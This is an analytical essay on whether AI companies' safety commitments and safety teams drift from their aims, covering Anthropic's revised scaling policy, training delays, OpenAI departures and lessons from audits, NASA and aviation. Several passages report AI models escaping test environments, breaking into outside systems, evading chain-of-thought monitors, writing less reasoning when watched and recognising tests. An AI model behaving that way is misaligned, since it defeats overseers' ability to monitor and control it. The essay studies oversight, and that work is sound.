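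The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could trigger costly safeguards or a pause. Version 3.0 removes some of this pressure, but it also changes one of the thresholds. The old policy required Anthropic to make a written case that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. The new threshold is a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one, and Anthropic no longer commits to writing such a case. Like the EPA program that revised its productivity index, Anthropic changed its commitment and its measure at the same time. It too could keep reporting results by the old standard for a few years.

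Whether Anthropic abandoned a real commitment depends on how binding the pledge had been. Williams and Freund point out that the first version let the company loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, and that the second extended this exception to cases where a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always change the policy but was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. One reader commented there that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company.

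The policy did affect some decisions. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, reports that safety staff warned Amodei in February 2025 that the Claude 3.7 Sonnet model might help someone create biological weapons. He delayed the release almost a week for tests, although rivals were preparing their own models and he was completing a multibillion-dollar funding round. In May 2025 the company activated stricter safeguards, at what it called reasonable cost. These decisions show that safety was one of its operative goals, but they required only modest sacrifices, and Anthropic dropped the pledge to pause before keeping it required much larger ones.

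In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz criticized Anthropic for giving up hard commitments but thought it better to break them openly than silently. Williams and Freund make a similar point. If Anthropic had kept a pledge it did not expect to honor, the result would have been decoupling. Version 3.0 is an open adaptation in that the company announced and explained the change. This could still be displacement, because an organization can also announce that it is putting competition first. By July 2026 the policy had reached *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which still has a section of recommendations for the industry.

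Google DeepMind never made such a strong promise, so it had less to withdraw. Anthropic describes Google DeepMind's framework as broadly similar to its own. But in February 2025, a year before Anthropic's revision, Google DeepMind had already presented some safeguards as recommendations for the industry and warned that whether it adopted them might depend on what other companies did. Looking only for broken promises would lead a researcher to judge Anthropic more harshly than Google DeepMind, even though their policies had become more alike.

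### Anthropic's stock market listing

On November 19, 2026, Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time and raised $81 billion, the largest such sale on record, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Scripps News reported that Anthropic's market value reached $2 trillion that day and later settled around $1.3 trillion.

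The listing could affect the company's goals in two ways. With $81 billion, it depends less on any single investor and can better afford to delay a product. But its new shareholders all have an interest in the stock price, which measures their satisfaction every trading day. The company has no comparable daily measure of how much it has reduced the risk from AI.

### Delays and a shelved model

Both companies made decisions in autumn 2026 that appear to put safety before revenue. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model got around security controls and accessed the internet without authorization. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, on September 28 because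 its researchers had safety concerns.

On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the start of pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model from November to January. It would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its safety progress by then. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security, mainly from the teams that train and run its models. It was now moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that Anthropic had also put off the general release of some advanced models until it could detect and prevent misuse more reliably.

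OpenAI acted after its safeguards had failed. Its managers then had commercial and legal reasons to stop as well as safety reasons, because a model that breaks into other companies' systems is a liability. Amodei said that no incident or credible concern about one had prompted Anthropic's delay. If that is true, Anthropic's decision is better evidence than OpenAI's that safety is an operative goal, although Anthropic's models had broken into three organizations' systems during earlier tests.

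The size of the sacrifice is uncertain. Amodei considers six weeks substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and six weeks is about half of a three-month lead. But METR, an independent evaluation group, had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, even if all work stopped for six weeks, the remaining 46 weeks of the year would produce as much progress as 92 weeks at the old pace. Smaller-scale research also continued during the delay.

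Anthropic also began waiting 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model in research to improve its successors. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days for much more capable models, and that he presents his company's own measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. As in version 3.0, Anthropic will do less on its own than it would like every company to do.

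### The skeptics' reading

Some people doubt that Anthropic gives up anything by delaying. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post on the forum LessWrong, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), asked whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks refining them anyway. Another replied that someone inside the company would expose a fake pause. That is plausible if the company is lying about the pause, but less so if the pause is real and also convenient.

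In September, Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis* reported that some skeptics thought OpenAI and Anthropic had financial rather than safety reasons to postpone their stock market listings. This does not explain Anthropic's delay, which the company announced 11 days after it listed. The timing raises a different question, because by then Anthropic no longer had to worry that the announcement would spoil the sale. Its shares rose 15.9 percent that day. Other news may have contributed, but investors evidently did not see the delay as a disaster.

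A third suspicion is that Anthropic talks about danger to obtain regulations that hurt its competitors. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, quotes this accusation from David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, but judges that the company's leaders sincerely believe in the risks. Amodei's proposed law would be unlikely to exclude small rivals, because it would apply only to companies building the most advanced models. Goal displacement can still occur, however, if leaders who believe in the danger keep concluding that their company has to stay in front.

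Amodei wrote in a November essay that he thought it possible to build AI safely, and "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". In a response, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Amodei does not explain how he would find out that he was wrong. Unless Anthropic describes what evidence would make it stop, outsiders cannot tell whether it is keeping this promise.

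### Evidence that would decide between the readings

Future decisions could help distinguish displacement, open adaptation and decoupling.

| Change | Would suggest displacement | Would suggest open adaptation | Would suggest decoupling |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's mission and structure | Directors approve releases they consider unsafe because a rival is ahead | Directors give up profitable releases and publish their reasons | The safety committee reviews releases, but managers ignore its objections |
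| Anthropic's version 3.0 | Each revision weakens whichever safeguard is about to become costly | Anthropic adopts stronger safeguards when it has a clear lead or rivals adopt them | Risk reports identify serious gaps that do not affect any decision |
| The delays and the shelved model | Work resumes because a competitor has released a better model | Work resumes after the company meets a standard it set beforehand | Staff and computers continue the same work under another name |

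The companies hold most of this evidence. Minutes of Anthropic's meetings would show whether managers chose January before the listing, what they expected the delay to cost, and whether they thought the decision risky. Computing records would show whether the delay reduced work on more capable models. OpenAI's records could show whether the Foundation's committee had any part in shelving GPT-6.1 Astra or managers acted on their own.

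The companies currently choose most of what outsiders see. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei admitting, about Anthropic's risk reports, that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Anthropic could make its delay easier to judge by publishing, before January, the safety standard its next model has to meet. Outsiders could then tell, without access to its files, if it began training without meeting that standard or lowered it at the last moment.

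## What the findings predict for safety teams inside AI companies

AI companies' own safety staff do most of the checking of new models. They test each model before release and write its system card, the safety report the company publishes with it. Some are red teamers, who attack a model to find its faults, and others study alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Their goal is intangible, while their colleagues can count revenue and users. Research on targets, symbolic policies and launch pressure supports five predictions about their work.

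| Prediction | Sign to look for | Finding that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Effort moves to what is counted | Scores improve on the company's own tests but not on tests that outsiders design | Results improve about as much on outside tests the company did not prepare for |
| Staff complete safety reports without changing decisions | Launch dates and safeguards stay the same whatever the tests find | Records show that managers regularly delayed, changed or canceled launches because of the findings |
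| Managers reread a standard when it would block a launch | Definitions loosen shortly before a model would fail them | Revisions tighten standards as often as they loosen them, and their timing has no relation to launches |
| Safety work that serves products outlasts work on unsolved alignment problems | Alignment researchers lose staff and computing time first when either is scarce | Their share holds steady through a long shortage |
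| Teams charged with the mission itself are the least secure | They close sooner than other teams of similar size and age | They last at least as long |

Most of the evidence so far concerns OpenAI, because it publishes long safety reports and many of its former safety staff have spoken publicly. A company that reveals less could have the same problems without outsiders knowing.

### Effort moves to what is counted

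A safety team can show executives its test scores but not the disasters it prevented. This gives the team a reason to work on the failures its tests record as a launch approaches. The multitask model predicts that if the same researchers would otherwise look for unfamiliar failures, they will neglect that search. Developers can also train an AI model until it passes a test without learning how it behaves outside the test.

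In 2024 Richard Ren, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues compared models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general ability. On many benchmarks, more capable models scored higher, so a company could present a more capable model as a safer one without doing any extra safety work. They called this "safetywashing". The models they tested are long out of date, and newer research has found a safety property that gets worse as models improve.

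Chain-of-thought monitorability is how well people can monitor a model through the text in which it works through a problem before answering. Pachocki (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, presents OpenAI's research on two imperfect signs of trouble: how well a model can reason without writing its steps down, and how well it can alter the written steps on request. Better basic training and some design changes improved unwritten reasoning, while later stages of training could increase control over the text. The study concludes that models will become harder to monitor in this way as they become more intelligent.

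Safety metrics can move in opposite directions, as they did with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. The table below compares it with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, using a figure from OpenAI's launch announcement and results reported in Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*. The last row comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models.

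| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Went beyond the authorized target on a difficult or impossible task | 48% | 0% | Better |
| Serious misalignment flags in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks | – | About half as many as Sol | Better |
| Altered its chain of thought when told to | 16.1% | 60.9% | Worse |
| Completed an unauthorized attack on simulated outside software projects | 6.3% | 29.2% | Worse |

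The figures on altered reasoning are for chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens (words or pieces of words). A still earlier model, GPT-5.5 Thinking, altered its reasoning successfully only 1.7 percent of the time. When researchers told Astra that they were monitoring its reasoning, it sometimes wrote much less. It wrote no reasoning during some of its successful simulated attacks.

This matters for the second row of the table, because a count of flags depends on what the monitor can detect. Suppose an older model misbehaves in 10 of 10,000 tasks and the monitor catches 8. A newer model misbehaves in 8 of 10,000, but the monitor catches only 4. Flags have halved, but missed cases have doubled from 2 to 4. OpenAI's monitors may also check what a model does, which would limit the problem, but a fall in flags cannot by itself show that misbehavior fell as much.

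OpenAI cautions that the evidence of evasion comes mostly from tests in which researchers told Astra to evade monitoring. The company found no sign that the model hid its reasoning in a code within ordinary text. It also considers Astra less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions overall.

The two tests of unauthorized behavior gave opposite results. OpenAI designed its test after the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which its agents escaped a test environment and broke into another company's systems. Its staff therefore knew which failure to look for, and the model then avoided it completely. AISI looked for a related failure and found more of it.

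That fits the prediction, but greater skill could also explain it. AISI's figures count completed attacks, so a more capable model could score worse without being any more willing to attack. The instructions also mattered, since the behavior fell substantially when AISI told Astra that anything not listed was out of bounds. Comparing how often each model attempted an attack under identical, explicit instructions would help separate willingness from ability.

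Such tests may become harder to interpret. OpenAI's report on a later model, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, found more signs that the model recognized when researchers were testing it. A model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test would get a good score without being safe.

### Reports that do not change decisions

A safety report can satisfy outsiders without affecting the launch, just as a risk assessment that nobody on the site reads can win a contract. Once publication becomes routine, staff may have to finish the report by the launch date even if they have not had time to resolve the problems they found.

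David Robinson led the drafting of OpenAI's frontier safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches, an average of one every three and a half months he spent at the company. In October 2026 he resigned and published an essay in The Atlantic titled "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care, as reported in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026).

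Robinson's main complaint is about how OpenAI handles risk. In an NPR interview, published by WBOI as *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), he said that releasing models and learning from the results had worked well for chatbots. He thinks that approach is too dangerous for systems that act in the world, and that they need layers of backup like those at an airport or a nuclear plant. In passages reprinted by thezvi, he says that, as far as he knew, he never met a colleague at OpenAI who had experience keeping airplanes or nuclear reactors safe.

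He also described how routine safety work can crowd out larger changes. Playtech's *Un lider OpenAI pleacă după 3 ani și jumătate*, drawing on Business Insider, reports that he could have stayed and argued for changes to staffing and culture, but that his team was so busy with current models that it had little time for such changes. This supports the mechanism better than the prediction, because being too busy to reform the company is different from having one's findings ignored.

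OpenAI replied that it does not let its models become more capable than it can safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down", according to Mint. It had just done so with GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI also adjusted when GPT-6.2 would refuse high-risk requests, because tests showed that users could more easily get around its safeguards. Safety findings therefore change some decisions at OpenAI, so the prediction can be true only of a typical launch.

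A red team may also affect a launch before writing its report, because engineers who know it will attack their model may fix faults in advance. Managers would then approve the launch on schedule, and an outsider might wrongly conclude that the testing had made no difference. To check this, an auditor would need the launch plan from before testing began and a record of each fault the engineers fixed.

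Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people who worked in or close to red teaming in China. They found that organizational resistance and inertia made red teaming less effective, and that some risks to vulnerable users went unseen until after release. They also warn, based on their review of earlier research rather than the interviews, that red teaming may become a formality, which they call means–ends decoupling.

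The interviews provide little evidence about the largest American companies. Only about six participants worked on risk inside technology firms, while others worked at universities, for government projects or for outside testing companies. More than half had under a year of red-teaming experience. Recruits also suggested further participants, so people with similar views may be overrepresented. The study gives good reason to look for these problems elsewhere but cannot show how common they are.

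### Standards that would block a launch

A safety standard usually contains a word such as "adequate" or "significant" that someone has to interpret for each model. Shortly before a launch, a strict reading may cause months of delay that a lenient one would avoid. Managers can sincerely prefer the lenient reading, especially if the last model they approved caused no disaster. The normalization of deviance at NASA happened in this way.

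Anthropic's revised policy fits the prediction, since it changed a capability threshold and loosened the requirements for models that reach it. OpenAI, however, acknowledged that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, the first released model to do so. This is only weak evidence against the prediction, because reaching the threshold required stronger safeguards but did not prevent the release.

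Monitorability will be a better test, because OpenAI calls preserving it a core goal. Astra uses a looped Transformer, a design that runs information through the same layers of the model repeatedly, so more of the work can happen before the model writes anything. Experts interviewed by Fortune (2026) worried less about Astra itself than about other companies following its example and extending the technique until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged Jakub Pachocki, who leads OpenAI's research, to help create an industry standard for monitorability.

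OpenAI's response to the Astra findings resembles NASA's handling of the O-rings in one respect. OpenAI acknowledged the problem, judged that the risk was probably limited to tasks requiring less reasoning, and released the model. GPT-6.2 Astra then proved better than its predecessor at evading monitors in some tests. But NASA was departing from a written design requirement. If OpenAI never set a minimum level of monitorability, it has no such requirement to reinterpret, though it could still become more tolerant of the problem.

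Managers may also revise a standard because they have learned something. Many of these standards predate models of this kind, and some will be badly designed. But learning should sometimes make standards stricter, even when that is inconvenient.

### Product safety and unsolved alignment problems

Some safety work pays for itself quickly. A company loses business if its chatbot insults customers or leaks their data, so product managers will defend the team that prevents this. Research on how to control a system more intelligent than its makers may take years and produce nothing a customer can use. It also competes with product teams for computers.

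OpenAI created its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work on that second problem. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team. The company promised it 20 percent of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. Both leaders resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dispersed the team. Leike said he resigned because the company had prioritized "shiny products" over safety (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*). He also wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing time, and people familiar with the team told a reporter that it never received the promised share.

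A broken promise of computing power is better evidence than a resignation, because it concerns the resources the company put toward its stated aim. Ideally, we would compare how much computing power other teams requested and received. If product teams also got far less than OpenAI had promised them, a general shortage could explain the broken promise.

The evidence from departures is less consistent. Fortune (2024) named eight more researchers who had left by August, including the cofounder John Schulman. But Schulman, who joined Anthropic to concentrate on alignment, said that OpenAI's leaders had supported such research. Leike also moved to Anthropic, so both researchers' expertise stayed within the industry.

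The team that handled safety for released models lasted longer. Johannes Heidecke became its head in 2024, and his responsibilities included testing for dangerous capabilities. In July 2026 he announced that he was leaving, and OpenAI placed its safety teams under a vice president responsible for both research and safety. Stan (2026) notes in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that this was the second such arrangement in less than two years.

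OpenAI argued that the reorganization would strengthen safety. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, said that safety staff would have "an earlier and more direct role" in important decisions, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. The company had also hired a head of preparedness that year to deal with severe risks. Safety staff who work closely with developers may find problems sooner, but they may also find it harder to object when their own manager is responsible for finishing the model. Comparing how often their objections delay a launch before and after the reorganization should show which effect is larger.

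OpenAI continued its alignment research after Superalignment. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) devotes more than 25 pages to monitorability, and the company published its broader study that November. The prediction also becomes harder to test as the two kinds of work converge. Customers want agents that stay within their instructions, so OpenAI now advertises Astra's alignment as a reason to delegate work to it. Robinson has argued that the underlying problem is scientific, because nobody yet knows how to align more capable systems. The relevant measure is therefore how much staff and computing time OpenAI gives to research that its current products don't require.

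### Teams charged with the mission

An AI company's mission can be a precarious value, as adult education was in Los Angeles, because the people responsible for it may have little standing among colleagues who bring in money. If executives believe that every launch helps humanity, the product teams can also claim to serve the mission. A separate mission team then looks redundant until a product conflicts with the mission.

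Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* describes a close example. OpenAI created the team in September 2024 to promote the company's mission. In 2026 it moved the seven members to other teams and made their leader, Joshua Achiam, its "chief futurist".

Fast-growing companies reorganize often, so the closure may mean little. Besides Superalignment, OpenAI had closed a team that studied whether the company and the world were ready for artificial general intelligence, after its leader, Miles Brundage, left in 2024. If OpenAI closes or merges half of its small teams within two years, each independently of the others, the chance that these three would all disappear in that time is one in eight, which is not remarkable. People also remember these teams because they closed. A fair comparison would follow every small team OpenAI had in 2023 or later.

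After the team closes, the mission still has formal protection, because a committee of the OpenAI Foundation can stop a release. But a committee that meets occasionally depends on employees to tell it about conflicts. If none of them has that job, it may hear about a conflict only after managers have decided.

### Who resigns and who speaks

People who resign and criticize their employer are not a random sample of its staff. Suppose 20 of 100 safety employees think their company is reckless, and five of them resign publicly, along with one of the other 80. If journalists interview those six, five will call the company reckless, although four-fifths of the safety staff disagree.

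Other pressures keep critics quiet. Until 2024 OpenAI made departing employees sign lifelong agreements not to criticize it if they wanted to keep shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although the shares made up about 85 percent of his family's wealth. In 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for breaking rules on sensitive information. The dismissals may have been justified but could still make others cautious. The number of public resignations could therefore overstate or understate the concern among staff.

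Some departures are also weak evidence for or against any particular prediction. Mrinank Sharma led research on safeguards at Anthropic until February 2026. Tech Brew (2026) reports that his farewell letter described constant "pressures to set aside what matters most". But Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* notes that he did not specify why he was leaving. His letter suggests that the pressures exist even at a company with a strong reputation for safety, but it does not show which decision they changed.

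Agreement from someone who stays is more informative, because they may lose something by agreeing. Achiam, who still works at OpenAI, called Robinson's core criticism correct and said that practices suited to the models of 2025 could no longer prevent serious incidents. Another OpenAI employee, who posts as roon, defended the company's habit of releasing models and learning from experience as a "massive success". An anonymous yearly survey of everyone on the safety teams, including people who have left, would be better evidence than any of these statements.

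### The comparison with past disasters

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that AI companies are already drifting toward failure. They draw on Challenger, the Boeing 737 MAX and the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators had grown used to handling small faults informally. From these cases they take four conditions:

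- pressure to produce
- false confidence from earlier successes
- poor flow of information between groups
- weak independent oversight

The comparison is most convincing on oversight. AI companies write many of their own safety rules and judge whether they have met them, much as Boeing employees reviewed Boeing's designs for the regulator. Barkett and colleagues also point out that a company can complete every required procedure and still release something dangerous, which is one way the five predictions could come true together.

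The researchers chose disasters that investigators had documented unusually well, and they acknowledge that such cases show how the process works, not how often it ends in failure. Suppose 80 of 100 organizations running hazardous technology have all four conditions, and four of those 80 suffer a disaster. A researcher who studied only those four disasters would find all four conditions every time, but would miss the 76 organizations that had the same conditions and avoided disaster.

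Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies that found similar patterns in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. Because the patterns are so widespread, they are less useful for identifying the organizations in most danger. Part of the evidence that safety concerns fail to reach AI executives comes from public resignations.

AI also lacks the settled engineering standards that NASA and Boeing had. Barkett and colleagues think this makes drift easier, because each company takes the industry's current practice as its baseline. They may be right, but the lack of standards also makes their theory harder to refute, since a critic can call almost any release a departure from what a careful company would have done. A stronger study would score AI companies on the four conditions now, along with airlines and nuclear operators that have good safety records, and then compare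 how many serious incidents each has over the following years.

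## What keeps measures and procedures tied to the aim

The right remedy depends on what went wrong. A better bonus plan would not help safety staff whose managers ignore their reports, nor would an outside audit help managers who sincerely mistake a test score for safety. Most remedies are also rules or measures, so staff can come to treat them as ends too.

### When rewards distort effort

The simplest remedy is to attach weaker rewards to the measure. Wells Fargo stopped setting product sales goals for branch employees in autumn 2016, which removed the main reason to open unauthorized accounts. But weakening a reward also weakens any good effects it had. Deaths fell in English emergency departments under a strict four-hour target, so more patients might have died under a weaker one. A company can also formally abolish a bonus while its managers keep promoting whoever has the highest numbers.

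A second remedy is to use several measures, since it is harder to raise all of them without doing the work. But Ridgway complained that employees then have to judge which measure matters most. Long lists of measures can also become a formality. Managers of English hospitals knew that only a few of the many targets in their ratings mattered.

A third remedy is to keep employees uncertain about what the employer will reward, an approach the economists Florian Ederer, Richard Holden and Margaret Meyer analyzed in 2018. Suppose a help desk technician has ten hours to divide between easy and hard requests. If the company pays $10 for each hour of either kind, she can spend all ten hours on easy requests and earn $100. Suppose instead that the company will toss a coin afterwards to choose one kind and pay $20 an hour for that kind only. Ten hours on easy requests would earn her either $200 or nothing,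 while five hours on each kind would earn $100 for certain. Her average pay is the same either way, so a technician who dislikes risk will divide her time.

Ederer, Holden and Meyer found that keeping employees uncertain about which task will be rewarded works best when the employer badly needs both tasks done and the employee only slightly prefers one of them. An employee with a strong preference may concentrate on her preferred task and hope it is the one rewarded, and she may want higher pay for accepting the uncertainty. Their result is theoretical, and employees might resent a lottery in ways the model leaves out. Secrecy also wears off. Fraternities keep files of old examinations, and an AI company that has seen a safety test can train its next model to pass it.

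### When people mistake the measure for the aim

Experiments suggest that managers are less likely to treat a measure as if it were the strategy itself if they help choose the strategy, or if they can explain unusual decisions to a superior who reads the explanations. Both remedies remind people why the measure exists. No organization has tried either one for long enough to show whether the effect lasts.

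Few employees can take part in choosing a strategy, and letting the rest discuss it seems to achieve little. Explanations take time to read. If 20 employees each write half a page a week, their supervisor has ten pages to read and may start skimming. If she does, employees will notice and begin reusing last month's wording. In the chess experiment, explanations that the boss did not read gave no protection.

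### When rules outlive their purpose

An expiry date shifts the burden of proof to those who want to keep a rule, because the organization drops the rule unless someone defends it. Colorado applied this idea to state agencies in 1976 with the first "sunset law", which closed an agency on a set date unless the legislature renewed it. About three dozen states had adopted such laws by the early 1980s, but many later repealed or suspended them. The reviews took a lot of staff time and closed few agencies. Legislators can also renew every agency on the list without much thought, so that the review itself becomes a procedure nobody questions.

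In *Camping on Seesaws*, Hedberg, Nystrom and Starbuck (1976) doubted that scheduled reviews could protect an organization from change. Redesigning an organization takes so long that planners have to forecast the conditions it will face, and their forecasts are often wrong. A thorough redesign also makes an organization's parts more dependent on one another, so one part is harder to change when a forecast fails.

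"Camping on Seesaws" (Hedberg, Nystrom and Starbuck, 1976) compares the usual well-planned organization to a palace and recommends one more like a tent, in which the people who do the work also redesign it. They treat each method as an experiment and discard even adequate methods to try new ones. Outside designers only help them get started, partly because employees tend to undo a consultant's changes after the consultant leaves.

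This addresses what Merton, following Veblen, called trained incapacity. Hedberg and colleagues argued that a routine teaches people which signals to respond to, so they overlook signs that the routine no longer fits. When they do notice, they first try other routines they know.

There is little evidence that "tents", organizations designed to change easily, perform better. Hedberg and colleagues cite a study of 21 companies in which formal planning and agreement on objectives had no link to financial results, while informal communication and varied sources of information were associated with better results. The study does not show that a company would gain by planning less, because the sample is small and cause cannot be separated from effect. Constant experimentation would also be dangerous in some workplaces, such as refineries.

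"Camping on Seesaws" (Hedberg, Nystrom and Starbuck, 1976) includes the maxim that "goals merit minimal faith". Holding goals loosely may help an organization whose aim is obsolete, but it makes displacement harder to detect because the organization can describe any drift as learning. A safer compromise would be to let staff revise their methods freely but require an open decision to change the aim.

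### When policies and reports diverge from practice

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, began requiring highly polluting plants to hire outside auditors in 1996. An auditor visited three times a year, measured the plant's pollution and reported to the state regulator. As safeguards, an audit firm could work for the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their certification. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so it could replace one who reported high pollution.

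Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost around 40,000. Many auditors probably did not take all the readings they reported. The regulator considered the reports too unreliable to use and gave them little more than a formal review.

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe an experiment they ran with the regulator in 2009 and 2010. They randomly chose 233 of the 473 plants in the experiment for a new system.

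| | Ordinary audits | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central fund |
| Fee | About 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees, then 35,000 to 52,500 depending on accuracy |
| Checks on the auditor | Very few | Engineers repeated 20 percent of readings without warning |

The engineers who repeated the readings came from colleges that never audited these plants. They usually arrived within a couple of weeks of the auditor. Late in the second year, the researchers also sent them to some plants with ordinary audits, to check how accurate those audit reports were.

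In the ordinary audits, 29 percent of reports falsely put a reading within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, like the altered ambulance times in England. Auditors in the new system were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement did not come from choosing more honest auditors.

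Six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower among plants in the new system than among those in the ordinary one. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package and could not measure what each contributed. They argue that the parts depend on each other. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors known for leniency would still get more business, despite the checks. If auditors were assigned at random but nobody checked them, plants could bribe them. The experiment lasted only two years, and each audit cost nearly twice as much. The surprise inspections checked the auditors' work, so plants still knew in advance when the auditor was coming and could run their filters that day.

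More inspection alone is not enough. In a companion experiment, which the same four economists published in 2018, the regulator more than doubled a plant's chance of being inspected. Judged by the number of inspections, the program would have looked like a success. Inspectors also cited more plants for violations, but average pollution did not fall significantly. On the extra visits, inspectors did not find more of the extreme polluters, which were the plants most likely to face costly penalties.

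The effect of a visit can also end when the inspectors leave. The Joint Commission, an accrediting body, inspects American hospitals without notice. In a 2017 study of Medicare patients, Michael Barnett, Andrew Olenski and Anupam Jena found that 7.03 percent of those admitted during an inspection week died within 30 days, compared with 7.21 percent in the weeks before and after. The difference is small, but it suggests staff are more careful during inspections.

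### When schedules override safety

The Columbia board recommended that NASA set up a technical authority that would decide on every safety waiver, get its money from headquarters and have no responsibility for schedules or costs. A program manager could then no longer waive his own safety requirement, as Mulloy had done with the O-rings.

NASA set up the authority and soon revised it, so that engineers could take a dispute up a chain of command separate from the project's. The arrangement had its first major test in June 2006, when NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety voted against launching the shuttle Discovery because foam could still break off its tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. He reasoned that the crew could take shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle, and that a delay would create more schedule pressure later. The two officials put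 their objections in writing but did not appeal, and Discovery returned safely.

This was an improvement on Challenger, when the dispute never reached the top of the agency. But technical authority could not stop a determined administrator, and the schedule was still among his reasons for going ahead. The safe return does not show that he was right. NASA's rules still provided for technical authority 15 years later, after the shuttle had been retired.

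Since 1963, the U.S. Navy's SUBSAFE program has worked to make sure that submarines' hulls and the systems that keep water out are sound. The Navy created it after the submarine Thresher sank with 129 people on board. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a study of what AI developers could learn from disasters in other industries, discusses the only submarine the Navy has lost since then, the USS Scorpion. The Navy had shortened the Scorpion's overhaul and left out safety work to return it to service sooner. This record suggests that the safety work may have prevented other losses, although submarines and their crews' training have also improved in other ways since 1963.

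Confidential reporting helps managers learn of dangers they might otherwise never hear about. American pilots, controllers and mechanics can report mistakes to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, and they usually avoid a penalty if the mistake was unintentional and they report it within ten days. The FAA first ran such a program in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licenses. NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over in 1976. It has received more than two million reports and removes names before sharing them.

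The program has lasted because both sides gain from it. But reporting is voluntary, so the reports cannot show how common a problem is, and some people may file mainly to protect themselves. Nor is anyone required to act on a report. In November 2018, after the first 737 MAX crash, an American pilot used the program to complain that the airplane's manual was badly inadequate, and a second 737 MAX crashed four months later.

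A right to stop work lets the person who sees a danger act on it immediately. At Toyota, an assembly worker who notices a fault pulls a cord, and the line stops only if a team leader can't fix the problem in time. Each pull costs little, so workers use the cord routinely. Workers on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig also had the right to stop work, but a day's delay cost about $1 million. Nobody stopped the job before the explosion that killed 11 of them in April 2010. Federal investigators listed the failure to stop after several warnings as a contributing cause. In 2013 the offshore regulator made stop-work programs compulsory, although the rig already had one at the time of the explosion.

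Kroll and colleagues argue that letting people raise a concern achieves little unless the organization has agreed beforehand to treat that concern as decisive. Their best example is the "error budget", which engineers who keep large websites running often use. If a company promises that a service will work 99.9 percent of the time, the budget is about 43 minutes of failure in a 30-day month. Once those minutes are gone, the engineers can refuse to launch new features. Executives can overrule them, but doing so is deliberately awkward and leads to a written review.

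Like a technical authority, the error budget changes who has to make the case. It works partly because failures are easy to time and partly because customers leave an unreliable website, which gives the company its own reason to keep the promise. Kroll and colleagues think that where safety conflicts with a company's interests, pressure has to come from outside, such as from regulators.

### Embedded evaluators, the White House accord and Illinois SB 315

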